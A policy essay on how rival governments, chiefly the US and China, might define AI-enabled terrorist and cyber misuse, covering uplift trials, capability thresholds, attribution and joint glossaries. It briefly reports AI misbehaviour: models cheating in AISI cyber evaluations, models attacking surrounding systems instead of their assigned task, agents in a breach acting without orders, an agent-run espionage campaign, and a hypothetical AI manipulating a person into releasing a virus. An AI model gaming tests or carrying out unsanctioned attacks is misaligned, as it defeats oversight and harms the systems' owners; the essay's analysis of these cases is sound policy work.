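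In late 2025, delegates again stressed that terrorism differs from legitimate struggles against occupation, according to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal) — 80th session*. Several thought it might be premature to call a conference and start negotiating the convention, because states still held "divergent views" on key concepts. In the same debate, delegations noted without apparent difficulty that terrorists misuse AI. The United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal) — 81st session* lists a working group on the convention among its plans for 2026, thirty years after the committee's creation.

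Governments made more progress when they described particular acts. The Assembly had asked the same committee to start with treaties on terrorist bombings and nuclear terrorism, according to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal) — 66th session*. The bombings convention dates from 1997 and applies to people who unlawfully and intentionally use explosives in public places to kill, injure or cause extensive destruction. By 2018 it had 170 parties. The nuclear convention took seven years to negotiate, Datan notes, but the Assembly adopted it by consensus in April 2005. Resolution 1540 also doesn't define "terrorist". Its prohibitions apply to any non-state actor who seeks the weapons it covers, whatever their cause.

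Procedure partly explains the contrast, since the Security Council can bind every state by a vote of its fifteen members, while the Assembly was seeking consensus. The Council's task was also easier because no government defends a right to nuclear terrorism, whereas several defend armed resistance. Even so, Washington and Beijing could use the Council's method for AI. They could agree that no private person may use a model to make a pathogen, even if they disagree about which separatist movements are terrorist.

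### Intent, uplift and harm

Misuse can be defined by whether a person intended harm, whether AI made them better able to do it, or whether people got hurt. Intent is closest to the ordinary meaning. It covers a would-be poisoner even if the chatbot refuses to help him, which matters for Chan's plan to share information about attempts. But a company sees only the request, and a student and a terrorist may type the same question. Casper points out that a model that can help with legitimate virology can probably also help someone create a dangerous pathogen.

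Intent is also a poor basis for classifying a scenario that O'Hanlon says worries Bengio, in which a superintelligent AI manipulates a rogue human into creating and releasing a lethal virus. The person may mean harm, but the plan is the AI's, so the event would be at least as much a loss of control as a misuse.

Chan's idea of uplift is based on how much difference the AI made, so applying it doesn't require inferring what an actor intended. Uplift can be expressed as the chance that an actor succeeds with AI divided by the chance that a similar actor succeeds without it. A ratio of 1 means that AI made no difference. Both chances are difficult to measure without helping someone to build a weapon.

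*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. The other group had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without instruction on tasks that model how someone could build a virus from its genetic sequence. The core sequence of tasks was growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

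Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Chance could easily explain the difference. Biology experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27 percent would succeed with AI and 12 percent without it.

This result doesn't rule out uplift from AI, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8 against 55.3 percent) and had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have been anything from a hindrance to a considerable help. Participants in both groups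 named YouTube as their most useful resource.

The trial tested models from mid-2025, and companies have since released much more capable ones. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. A new trial might well produce a different result, but it would soon be out of date too. This one ended in August 2025, and the paper didn't appear until February 2026.

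If two governments adopted uplift as their test, they would also have to agree on a baseline. Hong's team had to block the AI summaries in search engines to create a group that used only the internet, and few people now search without them. If the baseline included every model already available, a new open-weight model that matched the others would provide no uplift, even though the models together provided a great deal compared with the internet alone. A developer could defend almost any release on those grounds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that experts do not agree on how much uplift for a novice is meaningful.

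A laboratory trial also measures only part of the danger. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* separates AI's effect on terrorism into the rate of attempts, the rate of success and the severity of successful attacks. AI could increase the number of attempts by making an attack look feasible, even if each attempt were no more likely to succeed. Hong's trial cannot show how many people would try, because its participants were paid to try. Attempts can multiply quickly. The paper reports that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, though it attributes the transfer of expertise so far to people, not AI.

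Defining misuse by the harm it causes looks more objective. Casper and his co-authors count a terrorist attack that involves AI as a major event if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. They took these figures from existing frontier AI laws, and California's SB 53 has a very similar threshold. Rival governments could apply such a threshold without trusting each other much, since a massacre is hard to hide. But it can identify misuse only after the harm is done, it still depends on how "terrorism" is defined, and it doesn't specify how much the AI must have contributed. Casper mentions an attack in India in which someone consulted AI models about harmful compounds such as ricin, but that doesn't prove the models made an attack possible.

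A high threshold would also miss many small harms. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. A recruitment video may contribute to several attacks over several years, none of which causes 50 casualties.

The definitions give different answers in these invented cases:

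| Case | Misuse by intent? | Misuse by uplift over internet search? | Over the Belfer paper's line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man who wants to poison his neighbours asks a chatbot how to make ricin, and it refuses | Yes | No | No |
| A gang uses a model to write fraudulent emails and steals $5 million | Yes | Probably, if the model let it reach far more victims | No |
| A novice who wants to start an epidemic gets halfway to a virus with a model's help, then gives up | Yes | Yes if partial progress counts, no if only a finished virus does | No |
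| A terrorist kills 60 people with a bomb after asking a model for facts found in any chemistry textbook | Yes | No | Yes, if any use of AI makes an attack "AI-enabled" |

A list of forbidden acts, modelled on the bombings convention, would avoid much of this difficulty. It could forbid anyone without lawful authority from using AI to make, or try to make, a biological or chemical weapon, and leave the measurement of uplift to the engineers who decide how tightly to guard a model. Much of that ban is already law, since Resolution 1540 requires every state to prohibit non-state actors from developing such weapons, or attempting to, by whatever means.

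The resolution contains less about the companies that supply the tools. It requires controls on "related materials", which include technology on national control lists that could help someone develop the weapons. A government could arguably bring an AI model under that clause by adding the model to its list, but the resolution does not require this.

Governments would also have to decide which acts to list as misuse. A September 2026 opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urged AI laboratories to treat conventional attacks as nearly as important as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. An ordinary bomb can kill more than 50 people, and terrorists use bombs far more often than biological weapons. But miners and demolition crews also need to know about explosives, and a ban on helping armed groups would revive the argument over resistance to occupation. A list confined to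 biological and chemical weapons would be the easiest for Washington and Beijing to sign, but it would leave out most terrorist attacks.

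## Where does AI-enabled cyber misuse begin?

Governments have no agreed line between acceptable and unacceptable uses of AI in hacking, mainly because they hack too. The United States and China have both renounced biological weapons by treaty, so a rule against terrorists making them would not restrict either government further. Neither has renounced breaking into foreign networks. The United States has Cyber Command and the NSA, and China has a military Cyberspace Force and the Ministry of State Security. A definition that covered everything a criminal gang might do with an AI model would also cover much of what these agencies do.

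Negotiators could draw the line by who acts, what they attack, what the operation does, or how capable the AI model is.

| Line drawn by | What it forbids | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Intrusions by anyone without a state's authority | The same intrusions by a state's own agencies |
| Target | Attacks on protected systems, such as power grids, whoever carries them out | Intrusions into everything else |
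| Effect | Operations with a specified result or purpose, such as physical damage or commercial theft | Ordinary spying, and waiting inside a network without doing harm |
| Model capability | Developing or releasing a model above a set level without safeguards | Attacks with weaker models, and any use by people who have approved access |

Governments tried versions of all four before AI agents could hack. They also argued about what the subject was.

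### Cybersecurity or information security?

Western governments use "cybersecurity" to mean protecting computers, networks and data from intrusion and damage. Russia and China prefer "information security", which also covers the content of the information. In 2009, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional body in which both are leading members, adopted an agreement that treated information as a threat if it was harmful to another state's political system or its spiritual and cultural life. Two years later, Russia, China and two Central Asian states proposed a code of conduct at the UN under which governments would have curbed information that undermined other countries' stability. Western governments thought the code would legitimise censorship.

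AI makes the difference more important. Suppose an activist abroad uses a model to write thousands of posts supporting a protest in a Chinese city. An American official would see no cyber attack, because the activist has not broken into any computer, but a Chinese official could reasonably call the posts an attack on information security. Russian and American experts once tried to settle such differences with a glossary. The United States and China could avoid most of the problem by limiting their text to intrusion, disruption and theft in computer networks, and leaving content to other talks.

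American officials stretch the word too. In September 2026 the FBI, the NSA and CISA issued their complaint about Chinese firms copying American models as a joint cybersecurity advisory, according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. China's commerce ministry replied that distillation is "a normal technical and commercial issue", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). A firm that collects a model's answers through customer accounts may well be violating its contract, but it probably isn't breaking into a computer system. If the Americans insisted on including distillation in the definition, the Chinese would have a good argument for including hostile posts.

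### The actor: criminals and officials

The most developed definition based on the actor is in the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. Mishra (2025) writes in *Sixty-Five Nations Sign First UN Treaty To Fight Cybercrime* that it covers acts ranging from ransomware and financial fraud to sharing intimate images without consent. The convention lists acts that every party must criminalize, such as intentionally gaining access to a computer system "without right", intercepting data, and interfering with data or systems, but it does not define "cybercrime" itself.

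Most of this applies to AI unchanged. Someone who uses a model to get into a bank's computers has committed the same offence as someone who does it by hand, and a prosecutor doesn't have to measure how much the model helped. But the offences require intent, so they fit poorly when an agent attacks without instruction. They also barely cover developers. The convention covers programs "designed or adapted primarily" for committing these offences, and exempts tools for authorised testing. That clause probably excludes a general-purpose model, but it might cover one that someone had retrained for hacking and sold to criminals.

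The words "without right" make the convention acceptable to governments that employ hackers. A government that orders an intelligence officer to break into a foreign ministry's computers believes the officer has the right to do so. The phrase comes from an older treaty, the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001, whose official commentary explains that the treaty does not affect what governments lawfully do to protect national security.

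By late September 2026, the UN convention had 95 signatories, including the European Union, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea had signed, as had the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Canada. Only Azerbaijan, Qatar and Vietnam had ratified it, and it needs 40 parties to enter into force. The United States was not among the signatories. After the signing ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025, a State Department spokesperson told The Record that Washington "continues to review the treaty". The convention is open for signature until 31 December 2026, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime.

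The United States belongs to the Budapest Convention, which had 82 parties in June 2026 according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). China and Russia have never joined it. Negotiators of the UN convention took its core hacking offences largely from the Budapest text, so the United States and China have signed different treaties with nearly the same definition of hacking. They could copy that wording into an AI agreement without either conceding much.

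This agreement is more limited than it appears, because states can narrow the offences when they join. Azerbaijan will treat unauthorised access as a crime only if the intruder bypasses security measures with dishonest intent, and interference with data only if it causes serious harm. The dispute over content also affects evidence sharing. Parties are supposed to share electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years, and some countries punish speech that severely. Other parties can refuse such requests, but the requirement is one reason human rights groups opposed the convention.

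The negotiating committee is still working on the scope of possible additional protocols, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes (AHC & UNCC)*. A protocol would be a natural place for a rule on AI tools made for crime, but it would do nothing about governments that use them.

### The target: critical infrastructure

In 2015, experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven voluntary UN norms of responsible state behaviour in cyberspace. All UN members reaffirmed them in 2021. Under one norm, a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that intentionally damages critical infrastructure or stops it from serving the public. Under another, a state should not knowingly let its territory be used for internationally wrongful cyber acts, which gives it some responsibility for gangs it tolerates.

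Defining AI-enabled cyber misuse by its target has a major advantage, because states do not have to agree on who is a criminal. An AI-enabled attack that shuts down a hospital would count as misuse whether a gang or an army carried it out. However, each state decides for itself which infrastructure is critical. The American and Chinese lists both include energy, transport, water, finance and communications, so a short common list should be possible.

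It is harder to decide what someone has to do to a protected system for it to count as misuse. In February 2024, US agencies said that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had broken into American energy, water, transport and communications networks so that they could disrupt them in a future crisis. China denied it. Even if the agencies were right, the norm may not forbid this, because it covers damage and disruption, and the intruders had apparently caused neither. The Americans saw the intruders' presence itself as the danger. A norm that banned it would also have to bind American agencies, which are unlikely to want to give up such access to Chinese systems.

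AI makes it riskier to leave this unsettled. If AI agents can search many networks at once, a government could gain access to far more infrastructure than its human hackers could, without damaging anything.

### The effect: what became of the 2015 pledge?

In September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property with the intent of giving "competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The agreement did not cover spying for national security. The same intrusion into an aircraft manufacturer could therefore be allowed if the stolen drawings were meant for the air force, but forbidden if they were meant for a rival firm. This distinction suited the United States, which says it does not steal for companies, but it is less natural in China, where the state owns many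 companies.

The evidence on whether China kept the pledge is mixed. In *Red Line Drawn* (2016), the US security company FireEye reported a steep fall in intrusions by groups it linked to China. The fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, and FireEye also connected it with Xi's military reforms, public exposure of the hackers and American pressure, including criminal charges against five Chinese officers. Another security company, CrowdStrike, reported attempts to break into American technology and pharmaceutical companies within weeks of the agreement. In late 2018, a senior NSA official said publicly that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed, and US prosecutors charged two men they linked to the Ministry of State Security with a long hacking campaign against companies. China rejected the accusations.

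The pledge may have reinforced a decline that had other causes, but it didn't prevent the later increase. Outsiders could rarely prove a violation, because they would have to trace the stolen data to see who benefited. AI could make this even harder by letting an intruder quickly sort the data from one large theft and pass different parts to different customers.

A threshold of physical damage would be easier to check, but it too could apply to government operations. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site. Journalists have attributed it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has admitted responsibility.

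### The tool: what went wrong with "intrusion software"

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of mostly Western states, plus Russia but not China, that coordinates export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. In December 2013, its members added controls relating to "intrusion software", which they defined roughly as software that evades a computer's monitoring or defeats its protections to take data or change how programs run. The aim was to stop companies from selling surveillance tools to repressive governments.

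The drafters tried to spare defenders by controlling the systems used to create, deliver or operate intrusion software, rather than the software itself. But they also controlled the technology for developing it, which could include explanations of how a flaw works, and defenders exchange these every day. When the US Commerce Department proposed rules to implement the controls in 2015, security companies objected that they might need a licence to report a flaw to a foreign manufacturer or share a testing tool with their own staff abroad. That autumn, Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a Tokyo contest where researchers demonstrate flaws so that manufacturers can fix them, because the licences were difficult to get.

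In December 2017, the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response from the technology control. They had taken four years to correct a definition that described the tool accurately but left out too much about who used it and why. Defining dangerous AI cyber tools would raise the same problem on a larger scale, because a single general-purpose model can find a flaw, help exploit it and write the fix.

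### High and Critical models

AI companies now set thresholds according to what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for cyber capability, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyber operations, by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

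A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. Both levels are meant to track the risk of "severe harm". This means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is far above California's threshold for a catastrophe.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls the High threshold "pretty vague" and points out that AI might help human hackers enormously before it automates their work. In a later post on cyber resilience, OpenAI said a model could qualify as High if it could "meaningfully assist" with complex intrusions, which is a much lower bar than automation.

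The critique also called the Critical threshold "extremely high", but OpenAI soon had a model that met it. The company first treated a released model as High in February 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out Critical capability in its forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that the model was Critical. Astra had found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system, both well protected, and turned them into working attacks. It also scored 100 percent on a public test of exploiting known flaws. Because the model might have seen that test's material in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra did much better on it than its predecessor.

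This is impressive evidence, but two products do not clearly count as "many" critical systems. OpenAI made an overall judgement that outsiders can't easily check. The framework called for a halt to further development of a Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused some training, strengthened its protections and then judged them sufficient for release, at first limiting the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Meanwhile, it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI wrote the threshold, decided when its model had crossed it, and could change what crossing it required. Rival governments would be unlikely to accept such an arrangement from each other's companies.

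### Could two governments use the same test?

A fixed exercise run by a public body is a better candidate for a common measure. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network attack called "The Last Ones", with 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The Decoder reported that in early tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all the steps in 3 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives later results of 6 of 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview and 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5.

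Suppose Washington and Beijing agreed that a model was dangerous if it completed the exercise in at least 5 of 10 attempts. The older version of Mythos Preview would fall below that threshold and the newer one above it, although they share a name. Chance would also decide some cases. A model with a true success rate of 50 percent would pass the test about 62 percent of the time, and one with a true rate of 30 percent would still pass about 15 percent of the time. More attempts would largely remove the effect of chance. AISI puts the cost of a full-length run at roughly $85 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, so a hundred runs would cost about $8,500.

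The testers' choices would be harder to standardise. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) per run and expects that recent models would do better with more. A government that wanted its own model to stay below the threshold could insist on a lower limit. AISI has also found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The simulated network has no active defenders, so a high score doesn't show that a model could defeat a well-run bank's defences.

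Different tests can rank models in opposite orders. OpenAI tested whether its models would attack surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 percent of tests without production safeguards, and Astra never did. AISI later found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both tests measured behaviour rather than skill, and both results may be correct. Two governments relying on different tests could still argue about the results indefinitely.

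Access to models is probably the largest obstacle. American and British testers have jointly evaluated China's Kimi K3 and found that it trails the leading US models, but Chinese testers have no comparable access to the strongest American models. Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, and MacCarthy and Schonander consider granting such access too politically toxic in Washington to put on the agenda. Each country could instead test its own models and report the scores, but the other would have to trust them. Sharing the exercise would make the scores more comparable, but developers might train their models to pass or fail it.

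A shared test could still help the two governments agree on which models deserve attention. AISI found that the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, so both governments have reason to expect that others will soon have abilities that are now restricted. MacCarthy and Schonander want the official talks to cover testing methods for cyber and other risks, but think the red lines around AI-enabled cyber operations suggested by the analyst Paul Triolo are too ambitious for now. Their caution seems right where capability tests are concerned, because no one can tell from a score alone whether a criminal, a soldier or a repair team is using the model.

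### The espionage case of 2025

A case from September 2025 shows how important it is to identify the user. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how people used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded, and it banned the accounts involved.

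Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one example, it worked for one to four hours, while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the results. But some of the passwords it claimed to have obtained didn't work. The operation was clearly AI-enabled if measured by the AI's share of the work, but people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Under a definition based on who made the important decisions rather than who did most of the work, the same campaign would look like a human operation that relied heavily on software.

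Anthropic attributed the campaign "with high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It didn't disclose how it had identified the group, as The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) points out. The next day, Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said he was not familiar with the report, objected to "accusations made without evidence" and said that China opposed hacking.

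Beijing has given similar answers for years. In 2023 it called a US security firm's findings "far-fetched and unprofessional" and complained that the industry rarely reports American attacks, according to Fortune (2023). In August 2025 a spokesman called the United States the world's largest "hacking empire", according to Global Times' *China expresses strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition to US* (2025). These denials don't show that Anthropic was wrong, and a company may have good reasons to keep its methods secret, since publishing them would help future attackers avoid detection. But even a government that had signed a joint definition would not have to accept an accusation it could not examine.

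The category of the campaign changes with the answer, even though the victims' experience doesn't.

| If the people behind the campaign were ... | ... it would count as |
|---|---|
| Officers of a state agency | State espionage, which a definition limited to non-state actors would leave out. It would break the 2015 pledge only if the purpose was to help companies |
| Contractors who sell to a state | Disputed, since it depends on whether they had the state's authority |
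| A criminal gang | Cybercrime, and misuse by non-state actors |

Anthropic adds that less experienced and less well-funded groups may now be able to mount attacks on this scale. If so, the size and skill of an operation will be weaker evidence that a state is behind it, and a state's denials will be more plausible.

Two governments could rely less on attribution by first describing an attack without naming who did it. They could then agree that someone had used AI to break into a hospital, and that neither of them approved, before arguing about who was responsible. This would not settle cases of ordinary spying, because one of the governments approves of it. It would also require evidence, and in 2025 much of that came from Anthropic's records of its user accounts. If the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no AI company would have had records to examine.

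## What have joint glossaries between rival states achieved?

Joint glossaries have helped experts from rival states learn what the other side means, but no later commitment is clearly based on one. Four projects have attempted a joint glossary since 2008, two on nuclear weapons, one on cyber conflict and one on AI. Experts working unofficially were willing to tackle the terms on which the countries' strategies differ, but the one glossary that governments wrote themselves left out several of the most important.

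### From a scientists' word list to a government glossary

The oldest of the four is the Chinese-English nuclear security glossary of 2008. A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, wrote it with a group of Chinese arms control scientists. The National Academies planned 18 months of work, starting around June 2007 and funded by the US Department of Energy. Physics Today's *US, China settle on nuclear terms* (2009) calls it a two-year project and reports that the glossary came out in November 2008, two months late because of an earthquake in Sichuan.

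Most of the glossary's roughly 1,000 entries simply match a word to its equivalent in the other language. The plan was to define only about 100 of them, so the total overstates how much the two sides agreed on.

One of the hardest terms was "assassin's mace". American strategists use it for a Chinese plan to overcome a stronger enemy with a sudden technological blow, particularly if the United States intervened in a war over Taiwan. The Chinese scientists dismissed the phrase as American jargon until they learned that Jiang Zemin, a former president of China, had used it in a speech. The definition the two groups then agreed on, quoted in Physics Today, describes a metal weapon thrown unexpectedly at an adversary and, as a metaphor, a unique skill used at a critical moment. It does not mention the military strategy that worried the Americans.

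In other entries, the scientists recorded differences. They gave four definitions of "nuclear weapon", including one from NATO and one from the Russian government. They also included "self-defensive nuclear strategy", China's official description of its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. Raymond Jeanloz, who chaired the American committee, found the process very useful and said the discussions had helped participants understand the ambiguities and implications of translations.

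The National Academies say that this work led to the P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms. The P5 are the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France, the five countries that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear-weapon states. The claim is plausible, since the five governments discussed sharing definitions at a conference in London in September 2009, ten months after the scientists published their glossary. But it is hard to prove. Britain had proposed the conference in February 2008, before the glossary came out, and the joint statements from the first three P5 conferences, reprinted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), do not mention the scientists' glossary.

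The governments worked much more slowly than the scientists. They set up a working group in Paris in 2011, agreed on a work plan under Chinese leadership in 2012 and published a first edition, with more than 200 terms, in 2015. At the end of 2021, China submitted the second edition on behalf of all five governments as a non-binding working paper for an NPT conference (United Nations, *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms*, 2021).

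The first edition covers technical vocabulary, such as nuclear testing, material production and safety. Li Bin, a nuclear policy expert at Tsinghua, pointed out at a Washington discussion reported by The Diplomat that the glossary did not distinguish deterrence from compellence. Deterrence means using nuclear weapons to preserve the status quo, while compellence means using them to change it. Li doubted that the distinction always holds in practice, since large wars grow out of small ones and it can be unclear who is changing the status quo.

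"Arms race" was also missing from the glossary. Li said China understands the term as a contest for global dominance, like the one between the United States and the Soviet Union. Linton Brooks, a senior American nuclear strategist, replied that the United States was no longer seeking superiority over a particular opponent.

Li's remaining example, "threat", matters most for AI. According to him, Americans see a threat only where someone has both the capability and the intent to harm them, whereas China treats any potentially dangerous situation as a security challenge. He illustrated this with an American nuclear warhead designed to penetrate the ground. The Americans considered it harmless to China because they had North Korea in mind, but the Chinese worried that it would make nuclear weapons easier to use. China's minister of state security followed a similar pattern when he objected to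 what Anthropic's Mythos model could do to Chinese infrastructure, whatever its makers intended.

The five governments probably avoided such words because they work by consensus and because a state that accepted a definition of compellence, for example, might then be accused of practising it. The scientists of 2008 risked less because their definitions committed no government. The gap in the official glossary remained for years. In December 2024, more than nine years after the first edition, China convened the five in Dubai to explain their nuclear doctrines to one another, and Britain took up the subject again when it became chair in 2025.

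### The Russian and American cyber terms

The cyber project shows that experts can also agree on single definitions of strategic terms, provided they leave some questions open. In 2011, the EastWest Institute, a New York think tank, and the Information Security Institute at Moscow State University published *Critical Terminology Foundations*, which gave agreed definitions of 20 terms in English and Russian, including "cyber war" and "cyber deterrent". A second edition in 2014 added another 20.

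The teams reached agreement by postponing the dispute over "information security", which for the Russians also covers content. They defined cyber terrorism as the use of cyberspace for terrorist purposes as national or international law defines them. Relying on existing law was a sensible way to finish a glossary, but it leaves the United States and Russia as free as before to disagree about who is a terrorist.

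In June 2013, Presidents Obama and Putin agreed to set up a cyber hotline and to exchange technical warnings. Their statement referred to "information and communications technologies", a neutral phrase that let the Americans keep saying "cybersecurity" and the Russians "information security". The glossary may have taught some officials what the other side meant, but the presidents avoided the disputed terms instead of adopting agreed definitions. The cooperation largely stopped after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

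### Two AI glossaries instead of one

The terminology working group of Brookings and Tsinghua experts first met by video in August 2023, according to Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). A month later, the two teams had 25 entries in common and planned to release a "US-China joint glossary", according to *CISS Holds the 2nd Meeting of the Terminology Working Group* (2023). In August 2024, each team published its own glossary instead.

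By then, they had changed their method. In Munich in February 2024, they discussed six terms, including autonomous weapons systems and lethality. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that they compared what their own governments' agencies had published rather than looking for the "lowest common denominator". Dong Ting, a member of the Chinese group, defended this approach at a panel discussion transcribed in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). She said that when the experts discussed "meaningful human control", they were trying to map how technological traditions and security cultures had shaped each side's understanding of it.

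A drawback of this method is that neither side has accepted the other's definitions. This is easy to miss in *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use* (Xu, 2025), an article in the state newspaper China Daily that describes the result as a "shared glossary" that provides a common framework.

Both teams are unofficial but close to their governments. The 14 people on the Chinese team included two professors at the National University of Defense Technology and two retired senior colonels. Colin Kahl, a former US undersecretary of defense, has led the American delegation. Many American entries come directly from Pentagon documents, though Brookings (2024) warns that none is official and that government policy overrides them.

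The teams turned from weapons to risks in Munich in February 2025. They proposed 20 risk terms, and each team defined nine, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The nine American entries include "strategic stability" and both intentional and unintentional escalation, the kind of terms the P5 governments had avoided. Parallel definitions make such terms easier to include, because a team can say what it means by strategic stability without persuading the other to agree.

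Definitions can differ greatly even within one country. The American entry for "catastrophic risk" refers to an event that would permanently harm at least 20 percent of a nation's population, or immediately make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. For the United States, the population threshold would be almost 70 million people, while California's SB 53 sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

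Defining loss of control took longer. The definitions appeared on 20 January 2026, eleven months after the Munich meeting. The table compares them with three related entries from 2024 and 2025. The Chinese entries come from Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024).

| Term | American glossary | Chinese glossary |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | People "are unable to direct or oversee an AI system", for reasons that can include misalignment, deception, self-improvement and self-replication | A system "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives", or people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene |
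| AI controllability | People can understand, regulate and manage how a system makes decisions and what it produces | Human judgment is part of research, development and use, so that people can direct, suspend or terminate a system and remain responsible for it |
| Meaningful human control | Operators make informed, conscious decisions, know enough to judge whether an action is lawful, and use a tested weapon they have trained with | People confirm the critical steps, such as verifying the target and going ahead with the strike |
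| Autonomous weapon | Once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention | Either "acceptable" or "unacceptable", and unacceptable only if it has five features, one of which is that nobody can stop it once activated |

### Where the definitions part

The Chinese definition of loss of control is much broader than the American one, because a system only has to miss its intended objective to meet it. Suppose a delivery robot takes a wrong turn while its operator watches, ready to switch it off. This is a loss of control under the Chinese definition but not under the American one, since the operator can still direct and oversee the robot. The second half of the Chinese definition, about people losing the ability to oversee a system or intervene, is close to the American wording and could be a starting point for two governments that wanted a common text.

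Li Qiang, who directs a military law institute in Beijing, wrote the Chinese entry in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). He adds two special kinds of loss of control. The first is behavioural, in which an agent leaves its predefined path with unpredictable physical consequences. The second is the spread of weapons knowledge to extremists and terrorists. Li takes this second kind from TC260's 2025 framework, and American experts would call it misuse.

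The Hugging Face breach would probably count as a loss of control in both glossaries, because the agents were neither pursuing their makers' objective nor under effective oversight. It fits Li's behavioural category less clearly, since it had no known physical consequences.

Li also suggests applying to AI systems two tests that international lawyers use to decide whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it helps organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions as well as funding, training or equipping it. It has "effective control" only if it gave direct orders for the particular acts. In Li's version, an AI system takes the place of the armed group.

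Li does not choose between these tests, but the choice would matter a great deal after a breach. By analogy, OpenAI arguably had overall control of its agents, because it had trained them, equipped them and set up the exercise. It did not have effective control of the break-in, because nobody had ordered it. A government would prefer the overall control test if it wanted to hold the company responsible, and the effective control test if it wanted to avoid blame.

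"Controllability" is more likely to mislead because the two entries look so similar. The Chinese definition includes the power to suspend or terminate a system. The Americans put the ability to deactivate a system under a separate term, "governability", which they took from the Pentagon. If officials agreed to work on controllability, the Chinese delegation would expect to discuss off switches, while the American delegation might bring people who study how models reach decisions.

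The weapons entries are relevant to Bessent's November 2026 remarks about keeping humans involved in military decisions. Under the American definition, an officer who launches a drone that finds and attacks enemy radars by itself might have meaningful control if he knew enough about the targets and the drone had been properly tested. Under the Chinese definition, someone would have to confirm each target before the strike. The Chinese team notes that "meaningful human control" is not an official military term in China, so the Chinese government might be less strict in practice.

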